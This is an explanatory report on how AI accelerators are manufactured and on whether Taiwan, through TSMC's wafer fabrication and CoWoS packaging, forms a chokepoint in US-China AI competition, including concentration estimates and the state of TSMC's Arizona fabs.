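# Taiwan's advanced chip production as a chokepoint in US-China AI competition

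## How AI chips are made and which steps happen in Taiwan

Developers train and run advanced AI models on accelerators, chips built for the enormous number of multiplications that these models require. American companies design most of the best accelerators. Nvidia sells the most, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design their own. None of the four owns a factory that could make these chips, so they rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is based in Hsinchu in north-western Taiwan and makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

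China claims Taiwan as its territory. The United States sells the island weapons and competes with China in AI. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off most new supplies of computing power for AI, usually called compute. How serious that would be depends on which production steps happen on the island, how long they take, and how hard they would be to do elsewhere.

### From design to server

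Nvidia announced in November 2026 that racks of Rubin, its newest accelerator, had begun shipping in volume in the third quarter, with TSMC supplying both the silicon and the packaging. The table below uses Rubin as an example to show the main steps in making an AI chip. The times for testing, memory and packaging are from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip production. The fabrication time is a general industry estimate for leading-edge chips, not specific to Rubin.

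| Step | Main companies and places | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, California | A year or longer |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, mostly Taiwan | Three to five months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, a US company with plants in several countries | Must be ready 8–16 weeks before the accelerator ships |
| Wafer testing and cutting | TSMC and specialist firms, Taiwan | 1–4 weeks |
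| Advanced packaging and final test | TSMC and partners, mostly Taiwan | About 8 weeks |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others, in Taiwan and abroad | Varies by site |

Turning a blank wafer into a finished accelerator takes roughly five to seven months. The figures are approximate. The *Methodology* assumes that TSMC completes a wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator ships, while a separate analysis by Epoch AI places the processor's fabrication 16 weeks before shipment. During shortages, Nvidia has waited more than a year for some supplies.

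**Design.** Nvidia's engineers turn performance targets into a detailed logical model, then use specialised software to convert it into a physical layout. Long before production, the foundry (the company that will manufacture the chip) gives the designer a "process design kit", the data needed to design for one of its manufacturing processes (Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*). A layout for TSMC's process will not work on Samsung's or Intel's without substantial redesign. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in 2024 that the company could move orders to other suppliers if it had to, but that the quality of its chips would probably fall (Taipei Times, 2024).

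The manufacturer uses the finished layout to make photomasks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit. If engineers find a mistake after this point, they almost always need new masks, which takes months and costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. Even when the first chips work, a complex design typically takes 9 to 12 months to enter production.

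**Wafer fabrication.** A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, shine ultraviolet light through a photomask to print a pattern, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this layer by layer to build the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, then add layers of metal to wire them together. The sequence has hundreds of steps. Rubin uses N3P, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process, as TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* reported. TSMC's main 3 nm fabs (chip factories) are in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000. Each wafer holds dozens of usable accelerator dies, the rectangles of silicon that become separate processors.

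**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time a processor spends waiting for data by stacking memory chips, connecting them vertically through the silicon, and placing the stacks beside the processor. Only three companies make it in quantity. Nvidia checks their work closely. In March, DIGITIMES (2026) carried a report that Nvidia had repeatedly visited Samsung's packaging site in Cheonan, South Korea, to verify memory for Rubin. The stacks have to arrive before packaging begins, so a late memory shipment delays finished processors.

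TSMC's main advanced packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), joins processors and memory. The processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring, which sits on a substrate that connects the package to the circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, combined two large processor dies with eight HBM stacks. A packaging failure can ruin both the processor and the memory. I-Connect007 reported that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan in late 2025, so even the wafers TSMC made for Nvidia in Arizona had to be shipped there for packaging.

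Nvidia is now adding packaging capacity with Amkor, an American company, and SPIL, a Taiwanese one. It is also paying for more substrates. Kinsus, a supplier in Taoyuan, near Taipei, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Although substrates are among the simpler parts of the package, Kinsus does not expect production to start until the second half of 2027 and is aiming for the third quarter of 2028 for the additional capacity.

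The step that limits AI chip output has changed over time. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies (the processor silicon). Packaging and memory limited AI chip production, while plenty of wafers were available that would otherwise have gone to phone and computer makers. Fewer such wafers are available now, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* ranks TSMC's 3 nm wafer capacity among the biggest constraints, perhaps the biggest.

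**Testing and server assembly.** Technicians test dies on the wafer before packaging to avoid attaching expensive memory to a defective processor. They test the finished package again, partly at extreme temperatures and voltages. Assemblers then mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into racks with networking, power and cooling. Most of these assemblers are Taiwanese, and Nvidia counts 25 factory sites in Taiwan that assemble components for its Rubin racks. But assembly is easier to relocate than fabrication, and several of the same companies run plants in North America. Nvidia says the whole Rubin supply chain includes more than 350 factories in 30 countries.

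A new product takes longer to go through these steps than the weeks listed in the table. Huang said in January 2026 that Rubin was in production, and said so again in March and at the Computex trade show in Taiwan. By Computex, shipments were still due to start in the autumn, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026).

### Why the process is hard to copy

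Chipmakers sell their manufacturing processes in generations called nodes, with names such as 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. The names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but they are now just labels. TSMC's "4 nm" process, for example, belongs to its 5 nm family. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and use less electricity per calculation, and both are important in a data centre with a fixed power supply. AI accelerators do not always use the newest node. TSMC started mass production at 2 nm in late 2025, but in the third quarter of 2026 that node brought in 8% of its wafer revenue, compared with 33% for 3 nm, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report on the company's results.

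The finest layers at these nodes require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the previous generation. Without them, a fab has to print a fine pattern in several exposures, and each extra exposure adds time, cost and another chance of misalignment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines.

EUV machines alone cannot explain TSMC's lead, because Samsung and Intel have bought them too. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, plans to introduce the next version, High-NA EUV, in 2030, after some competitors, and denies that the delay is a disadvantage.

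Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Dust, a slightly uneven layer or a drifting machine can each ruin a die, and large dies are the most at risk. In the simplest textbook model, yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² phone chip would have a yield of about 90%, and an 8 cm² accelerator die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, about 45%. If the defect rate doubled, the phone chip's yield would fall to about 82% and the accelerator's to about 20%. These numbers are illustrative, and designers reduce the effect by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Still, a foundry slightly worse at controlling defects could be a tolerable supplier of phone chips but a very expensive supplier of AI chips.

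Engineers reduce defects by running many wafers, tracing each kind of failure to its cause and adjusting the process. Much of what they learn is specific to a machine, a material or a building, and little of it is public. Even TSMC had early problems with its 3 nm process. In *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, Klingler-Vidra (2026) writes that money and equipment cannot replace decades of accumulated knowledge, dense supplier networks and the engineering workforce. She notes that TSMC flew thousands of workers from Taiwan to Arizona to train local staff.

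This is also why a new fab takes so long. On a 2026 earnings call quoted by SemiWiki, Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". Builders have to finish a clean room, then install and calibrate the machines. Engineers must then reproduce the process, and customers must approve the chips before large orders begin. TSMC can sometimes go faster in Taiwan, where it has an experienced workforce and nearby suppliers, but it still expects to wait well over a year for extra wafers. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

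### How Taiwan reached this position

In the early 1970s Taiwan lacked the capital and skills to compete with American and Japanese electronics companies. Officials, including the economics minister Kwoh-Ting Li, decided to concentrate on precision manufacturing and leave most of the rest of the industry to others. The government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute in 1973. In 1976 it persuaded RCA, an American electronics company, to license its chip technology, and the institute sent engineers to RCA for training. The institute's demonstration factory in Taiwan soon achieved higher yields than RCA's own plants. In 1980 the institute turned the factory into a company, United Microelectronics, and the Hsinchu Science Park opened the same year.

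Morris Chang, who had spent decades at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest, and the Taiwanese government provided 48.3% of the starting capital. The Dutch company Philips took 27.6% and contributed technology and patents. Most of the remainder came from wealthy Taiwanese families whom the government had pressed to invest.

Chang's idea was a company that would make only chips designed by other firms. Until then, most chip companies had run their own factories, and a designer without one had to rent spare capacity from a competitor. TSMC did not compete with its customers, so they could hand over their designs with less fear of theft. Klingler-Vidra describes how this reassured American and European firms and allowed companies such as Qualcomm, and later Nvidia, to do without factories.

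Orders from many designers kept TSMC's fabs full, which paid for the next node and gave its engineers more wafers to learn from. The better process then attracted more designers. Nvidia has used TSMC since the late 1990s. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 and moved its leading chips to TSMC about a decade later, when the company that had taken over those factories stopped pursuing the newest nodes. TSMC has made Google's AI chips from the start. Each new node also cost more than the last, and one company after another stopped developing them. TSMC expects to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026.

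### The political setting

The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan, which has its own elected government and armed forces, but Beijing regards the island as a province and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. Under that year's Taiwan Relations Act, it supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on the island. No treaty obliges it to fight, and for most of the time since, it has deliberately left unclear whether it would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. AI has given both governments a further interest in the island. Each expects the technology to affect military strength and economic growth, and a country's supply of compute limits how capable its developers' models can be and how many people can use them. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial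 Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over bottlenecks such as advanced chips may give states power that does not come directly from military superiority. Washington has acted on a similar view by restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing has invested heavily in its own chip industry, and in March 2026 a group of Chinese chip executives proposed raising self-sufficiency from about a third to 80% by 2030.

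## What a chokepoint is and whether Taiwan is one

The word "chokepoint" comes from geography, where it describes a narrow passage such as the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. People now also use it for supply chains, often too loosely, to mean any stage with few suppliers. Closing a village's only bakery, for example, would be a nuisance but not a crisis, because people could buy bread in the next village.

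A stricter definition has four conditions:

1. Users need what flows through the point.
2. Most of the flow passes through one place or one supplier.
3. Finding or building a replacement takes longer than users can wait.
4. Some actor is able to close it.

### Essential inputs and their price

An accelerator needs a processor, memory and a package, and extra memory cannot make up for a missing processor. Older chips can do the same calculations, but less efficiently. Accelerators already in service would keep running after a cutoff, so the essential flow is new accelerators, which developers need to add capacity and replace failed hardware.

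An essential input can still be cheap. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on AI supply chains, uses a standard result about costs to show what follows. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input, and x the amount of that input in each unit. The input's share of the cost is θ = px/C, and the effect of its price on the cost of the product is

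∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

If an input makes up 2% of a product's cost, a 10% rise in the input's price adds only about 0.2% to that cost. The smaller the share, the less the price matters. But a manufacturer that cannot get the input cannot make the product. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from such an input is losing access to it rather than paying more for it.

Akimitsu examines this for minerals. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, but gallium is a negligible part of a finished chip's cost.

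The same arithmetic applies to wafers. Suppose a $20,000 wafer yields 40 working dies, and an accelerator with two of them sells for $30,000. The accelerator then contains $1,000 of processed silicon. If TSMC doubled its prices and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, the buyer would pay about 3% more. If TSMC stopped deliveries, the buyer would get nothing. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

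Estimates for the whole electronics industry are similarly lopsided. The consulting firm BCG and the US chip industry's trade association, SIA, estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's foundries would cost the foundries $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers $490 billion (BCG and SIA 2021). They also estimated that losing $60–100 million worth of C4F6, a gas used to etch chips, could cost manufacturers of one type of memory $10–18 billion in sales.

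A cutoff would also raise prices, because buyers would bid against each other for the accelerators left on the market. In September 1999 an earthquake in central Taiwan cut power to the Hsinchu Science Park for six days, and memory-chip prices tripled. But higher prices after a cutoff would be a result of the missing supply, and they would not make it possible to build a new fab within months.

### How concentrated the supply is

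Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's market share and add up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here each s is a share written as a fraction, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. A company with 90% of a market contributes 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100 points. A single rival with the other 10% would add 100 points, while ten rivals with 1% each would add 10 points together. The largest suppliers therefore determine almost the whole score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, about 1.2 for a score of 8,100.

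US antitrust agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table shows Akimitsu's results for four stages of the AI supply chain, mostly from 2025 data. The last column applies the division just described.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
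| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | Top three companies, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Akimitsu points out that most public debate about AI competition concerns the models. Measured by usage, the models score only about 1,150, lower than every stage in the table.

The packaging score depends on how one defines the market. CoWoS is TSMC's own method, so TSMC naturally has most of the CoWoS capacity. Intel sells a competing method called EMIB, and counting it would lower TSMC's share. Akimitsu defends narrow definitions by arguing that customers cannot easily substitute one step for another. That is reasonable for accelerators already designed around CoWoS, but less so for those still being designed.

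The index also counts companies rather than locations. A blockade would stop every plant on the island, whoever owned it, but not TSMC's plants in Arizona. The useful number is therefore Taiwan's share of production, and the published figures for it are surprisingly poor.

### The market-share figures in circulation

The most common claim is that TSMC, or Taiwan, makes "over 90%" of the world's most advanced chips. A typical example, DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026), credits TSMC with over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI and gives no data source. TSMC's share and Taiwan's share used to be nearly the same, but they are diverging as TSMC makes more chips abroad. The meaning of "most advanced" also changes with each new node.

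The more precise figure of 92% comes from BCG and SIA's calculation of where the world's wafer fabrication capacity was in 2019. They found that Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for logic chips on processes below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8%. These processes, the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes, made up only 2% of world chip capacity at the time. They were the leading edge in 2019, but TSMC has since moved on to 3 nm and 2 nm.

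The figure has been presented as more recent than it is. Akimitsu lists "92% (Taiwan)" among market figures for 2025 and credits the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. But the cited report came out in 2021, so it cannot contain a 2025 measurement, and the number matches the one for 2019.

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same two organisations, puts Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm at 69% in 2022 and South Korea's at 31%. It forecasts that Taiwan's share will fall to 47% by 2032 as the United States' share rises from zero to 28%. Applied to countries instead of companies, the HHI falls from about 8,500 in 2019 to about 5,700 in 2022, still three times the antitrust threshold.

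Even the 69% figure is an imperfect guide to AI chip production. It measures installed capacity, so a half-idle Samsung fab counts as much as a fully used TSMC fab of the same size. It also groups old 7 nm lines with the 3 nm lines that make Nvidia's newest processors.

The claim that Taiwan makes 99% of AI chips has no clear origin. It may be roughly right if "AI chips" means the main accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, since all four companies rely on TSMC. It is too high if the term includes Huawei accelerators made in mainland China.

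| Figure | What it counts | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 90%" of the most advanced chips | TSMC's output, sometimes Taiwan's | Usually none given | Often none given, as in DW |
| 92% of leading-edge logic | Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm | 2019 | BCG and SIA |
| 69% of the same class | Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 90% of CoWoS packaging | TSMC's share | 2025 | TrendForce, a market research firm, cited by Akimitsu |
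| 99% of AI chips | Unclear | Unclear | No clear origin |

No one appears to have measured Taiwan's share for late 2026. For AI chips, the best proxy is TSMC's 90% share of CoWoS packaging, because TSMC still did all of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan in late 2025. Taiwan's share is probably still close to 90%, since some of the partners adding capacity are also Taiwanese.

### How long replacement would take

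BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. The estimate covers all of the foundries, including many that make older, simpler chips. Replacing only AI chip production would require fewer fabs, but they would be the hardest to build and run.

Recent experience gives little reason to expect anything faster. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC said its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). At 8% a year, capacity takes nine years to double. Governments and companies would move faster in an emergency, but they would need machines that are already scarce, and many of the engineers with the right experience would be in Taiwan.

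If production in Taiwan stopped, chips that had already completed the Taiwanese steps would run out long before a replacement fab opened. How long users could manage without new chips would depend on what they needed them for. A company that needed chips for a new data centre would lose money immediately, while a developer with a large stock of accelerators could keep training models. Both would wait years for supply to recover.

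### The 2026 shortage

A bottleneck is the step whose limited capacity currently holds back total output, and it need not be a chokepoint. TSMC has been the bottleneck for much of 2026 without anyone blocking its output.

In January, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had asked him not to worry about power or cooling, because TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and had to come first. In June he said TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also promised stable prices but warned shareholders that the company would not meet demand for a long time (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time...'*). Customers had the money but could not get enough chips, much as one would expect from the cost-share argument.

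The shortage covered both wafers and packaging. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described orders spilling over to other foundries, packaging companies and overseas fabs. When competition from Intel's EMIB came up that month, Wei replied that CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By October TSMC expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. 박 reported that the company had sent a team to the United States to check on data centre construction and electricity supplies. Even after allowing for limits on construction and electricity, and for its customers' finances, TSMC found more demand than it could meet.

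Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, explains the 2026 chip shortage in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written in January. TSMC's capital spending jumped in 2021 but then stayed roughly flat, and fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as the release of ChatGPT set off a rush to build data centres. Because new fabs take so long to build, the low spending in those years left too few chips in 2026. Thompson calls this the "TSMC brake".

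Thompson thinks TSMC behaved rationally. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are in buildings and machines, and they don't fall when orders do. TSMC bears the loss if it builds too much, while most of the loss from building too little falls on companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which miss out on sales. Pleading with TSMC to build more means asking it to take that risk back. In Thompson's view, only competition from Samsung or Intel would change its behaviour, but each customer has good reasons to avoid them. Getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and the chip is a small part of the cost of a whole system, so a customer that switched would risk its product to save very little.

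TSMC has since raised its planned spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and 张 reported that analysts forecast an average of $75 billion for 2027. Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. The company was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk plans to build, on condition that TSMC ran it. These moves fit Thompson's view that rivals would spur TSMC to invest, though rising demand could explain them equally well. Wei does not expect capacity to increase significantly until 2028 and 2029.

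Thompson rightly treats the danger from China as a separate matter. More investment can relieve a bottleneck, but it does not remove a chokepoint if the new plants are in the same place. According to 张, TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad. The new plants should ease the shortage while keeping most of the new capacity on the island.

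Other parts of the supply chain also show the difference between a bottleneck and a chokepoint. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom, which helps other companies design AI chips, was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers. A shortage of optical components or circuit boards can delay a finished system, but many companies make these parts and no single government could cut off the supply. In 2025, TSMC's advanced wafers were plentiful enough not to be the bottleneck, but a blockade of Taiwan would still have stopped most accelerator production.

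A shortage makes a closure more dangerous because it uses up the spare capacity that customers would turn to. It could also help in the long run by giving companies a commercial reason to find suppliers outside Taiwan. Thompson doubts that companies will pay to insure themselves against a war that may never come, but he thinks lost sales might persuade them to support Samsung or Intel.

### Who can close it

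TSMC has enormous commercial power over its customers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly open about the bargaining power its technology and scale give it. But a company normally uses such power to get better terms, and it earns nothing from chips it refuses to sell. Governments, however, may be willing to give up revenue to hurt an opponent.

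The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) developed the best-known theory of how governments do this, "weaponized interdependence". They observe that connections in global networks are rarely spread evenly. New members tend to connect to the hub that already has the most connections, because it is more efficient and has been improved through earlier use. Once everyone depends on the hub, it is hard for any one member to leave. Businesses build these networks to save money, and governments later find they can use the networks to coerce others.

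Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a network hub. In the "panopticon effect", the state collects information from what passes through the hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it stops others from using the hub or punishes them for doing so. Both require legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can give it orders.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. Banks set it up in the 1970s as a faster alternative to telegrams and telex, and by 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. SWIFT is based in Belgium, and the United States and its European allies can together make it hand over data or shut out a country's banks. Farrell and Newman argue that the internet is different because the United States can obtain information from the American companies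 at its centre but lacks the domestic institutions to make them cut off whole countries.

TSMC resembles one of these hubs. It gains experience from its customers' orders, and that experience attracts more customers. Three governments could each interrupt its supply in a different way.

Taiwan's government has direct jurisdiction over chip production on the island, so it could require licences for chip exports or demand to see TSMC's order books. Using this power broadly would seriously harm Taiwan, because semiconductors make up about a fifth of its economy, according to DW, and many of the customers are in countries whose support it needs.

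The United States has legal leverage over TSMC, which depends on American equipment, software and customers. It can use that leverage to stop TSMC's sales to China while orders from other countries continue. This ability is the closest match to the chokepoint effect.

China has no jurisdiction over TSMC in practice, but it has ships, aircraft and missiles within reach of the island. Farrell and Newman allow that states without control of a hub "may still be able to play a disruptive role", which describes China's position well. Force is a much cruder instrument than jurisdiction. A blockade could in principle let some cargoes through, but destroying a fab would cut off all its customers, including Chinese ones. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Threatening to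 close Taiwan's chip industry might give China such an advantage, but China would lose it by destroying the industry.

For new AI accelerators, Taiwan therefore meets all four conditions. The fourth requires only that someone be able to cut off the supply, even if they could not do so neatly or would not gain from it.

### Dutch machines and Korean memory

Two other suppliers to the AI industry are very hard to replace. ASML's EUV machines easily meet the first two conditions, since every leading-edge fab uses them and nobody else makes them. Replacing them would take a very long time. Research on EUV began in the 1980s, and ASML's machines did not reach volume production until 2018. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, according to BCG and SIA.

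Governments can also cut off the supply of EUV machines, and more selectively than China could cut off chips from Taiwan. The Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML, and the United States has leverage because an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light source. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China while TSMC, Samsung and Intel continue to buy them. ASML is therefore a chokepoint by the same definition, but a cutoff would take effect more slowly. A fab that could not buy new machines would keep making chips with its existing ones for as long as it could get parts and maintenance, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would interrupt the supply of chips within weeks or months.

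High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a less clear case. Accelerators need it, and AI companies already use nearly all of the supply. It has three producers, and its HHI of 4,174 is about half the score for packaging. But this score also treats companies from the same country as separate. If SK Hynix has 57% of the market, the index implies that Samsung and Micron have roughly 21–22% each, so the two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, together have almost 80%. Grouping the companies by nationality would raise the HHI to about 6,600.

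Losing either Korean company would leave a gap that the others could not quickly fill, and South Korea's government has the legal authority to restrict exports. Military attack is a less obvious danger than in Taiwan. North Korea could attack the plants, but South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American troops, while Taiwan has no such treaty or comparable garrison. HBM therefore clearly meets the first three conditions and meets the fourth mainly through export controls. A crisis in Taiwan would still affect HBM, because most of the memory made for accelerators has to go there for packaging.

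## How much AI chip production could be done outside Taiwan

TSMC has made chips in Arizona since late 2024. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs outside Taiwan, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. But an accelerator is useless if any part is missing, so capacity abroad is by itself a poor measure of how many could be made without Taiwan. A stricter test is how many accelerators factories elsewhere could still finish if nothing could enter or leave Taiwan.

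For any one model, the answer is the smallest of three numbers:

finished accelerators per month = min(D/d, H/h, P)

Monthly production of an AI accelerator outside Taiwan is limited by the supply of working processor dies, the supply of memory stacks, and the number of packages that non-Taiwanese plants can assemble for that model. Each Blackwell accelerator uses two dies and eight memory stacks, so 200,000 accelerators would need 400,000 dies and 1.6 million stacks. If no plant outside Taiwan can package the model, output is zero regardless of how many dies and stacks are available. Most announcements about new factories concern only processor dies.

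### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix for an American site and planned to spend $12 billion there. It now puts the total at $265 billion. When it broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump told the audience that the investment had reached $365 billion. The difference comes from $100 billion that C.C. Wei mentioned at the ceremony, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). TSMC said Wei had already announced that money in July, but the White House stood by the higher figure.

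The July announcement supports TSMC's version. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst referred to a new total of $265 billion and asked when the factories would open. Wei replied that the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customers.

Most of the dates in the table come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The installation date for the third fab comes from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and TrendForce reported the processes planned for the later fabs. A16 is a refinement of TSMC's 2 nm technology.

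| Site | Process | Position in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 (4 nm class) | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 (3 nm) | Building complete, machines going in | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 (2 nm) and A16 | Under construction, machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Early work | Probably after the third fab |
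| Fifth fab | Newer than A16 | Ground broken on 4 December | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 |

Yields at TSMC's first Arizona fab are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. The fab's N4 process is suitable for Nvidia's Blackwell, but Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, needs a 3 nm process, so the Arizona site cannot yet make its processor.

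TSMC does not appear to publish Arizona's share of its current output. Arizona produces none of the company's 3 nm or 2 nm chips, which together brought in 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The evidence for Arizona's share of N4 output is only indirect. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Phoenix in 2026. If each chip measured about 1 cm², a wafer might yield 550 good ones, and Apple would need roughly 15,000 wafers a month. Many of the chips are probably smaller, which would lower the estimate. TSMC describes the site's output only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, so Apple may well take a large part of it. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that Tim Cook has called Apple the site's first and largest customer.

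AI companies would need only part of the fab's capacity. At 40 working dies per wafer and two dies per Blackwell, 10,000 wafers a month would supply the processors for 200,000 Blackwells a month, or 2.4 million a year. The fab already makes Blackwell dies, and in an emergency Washington could press TSMC to prioritize accelerators over phone chips. Processor supply is therefore not the weakest part of the American supply chain for that generation.

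The second fab would extend this to Rubin. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that TSMC first planned to start production there in 2028, then moved the date to the second half of 2027. In October it brought the target forward again, to the third quarter, according to 张. The schedule is tight, because engineers were still installing machines in October, and qualifying a line after installation can take up to a year, or longer for advanced chips, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*. Engineers have to transfer and check more than 1,000 process steps, and each customer must then qualify its own designs on the new line. Since a wafer takes five to seven months to become a finished accelerator, even an on-time start would produce few Rubins before early 2028.

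Meanwhile, TSMC is adding 3 nm capacity in Taiwan at least as quickly. A new fab in Tainan should begin volume production in the first half of 2027, according to TrendForce (2026), and TSMC is converting 5 nm machines on the island to 3 nm production. It also plans a 3 nm fab in Japan, which would add to D without depending on Taiwan or the United States.

The City of Phoenix expects about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below to be in Arizona once the company has completed its announced fabs. This is the best available figure for the site's eventual importance, but it has no completion date and covers wafers rather than finished accelerators. In January 2026 TSMC's management said that Taiwan would remain the main production base, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary and transcript of the company's earnings call.

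Cost is a smaller obstacle than time. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. In 2025 TrendForce cited a forecast that prices at the American fabs could rise by more than 10%. A 10% increase in the fab's price would add only $100 to the $30,000 accelerator in the earlier example. Customers seem willing to pay it. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cited a report that they had already booked all the capacity of the first four Arizona fabs, three of which had yet to open.

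### Packaging outside Taiwan

In July 2026 TSMC still sent every Blackwell die made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026). TSMC had not yet opened a CoWoS packaging plant abroad.

In peacetime, it makes sense to fly wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, weighs a few kilograms and can contain several hundred thousand dollars' worth of processed silicon, so air freight adds very little to the cost. A separate packaging plant in Arizona would have needed its own machines, suppliers and trained staff to serve a single fab whose main customer sells phones. During a blockade, however, the dies would accumulate in Phoenix because they could not reach Taiwan to be packaged.

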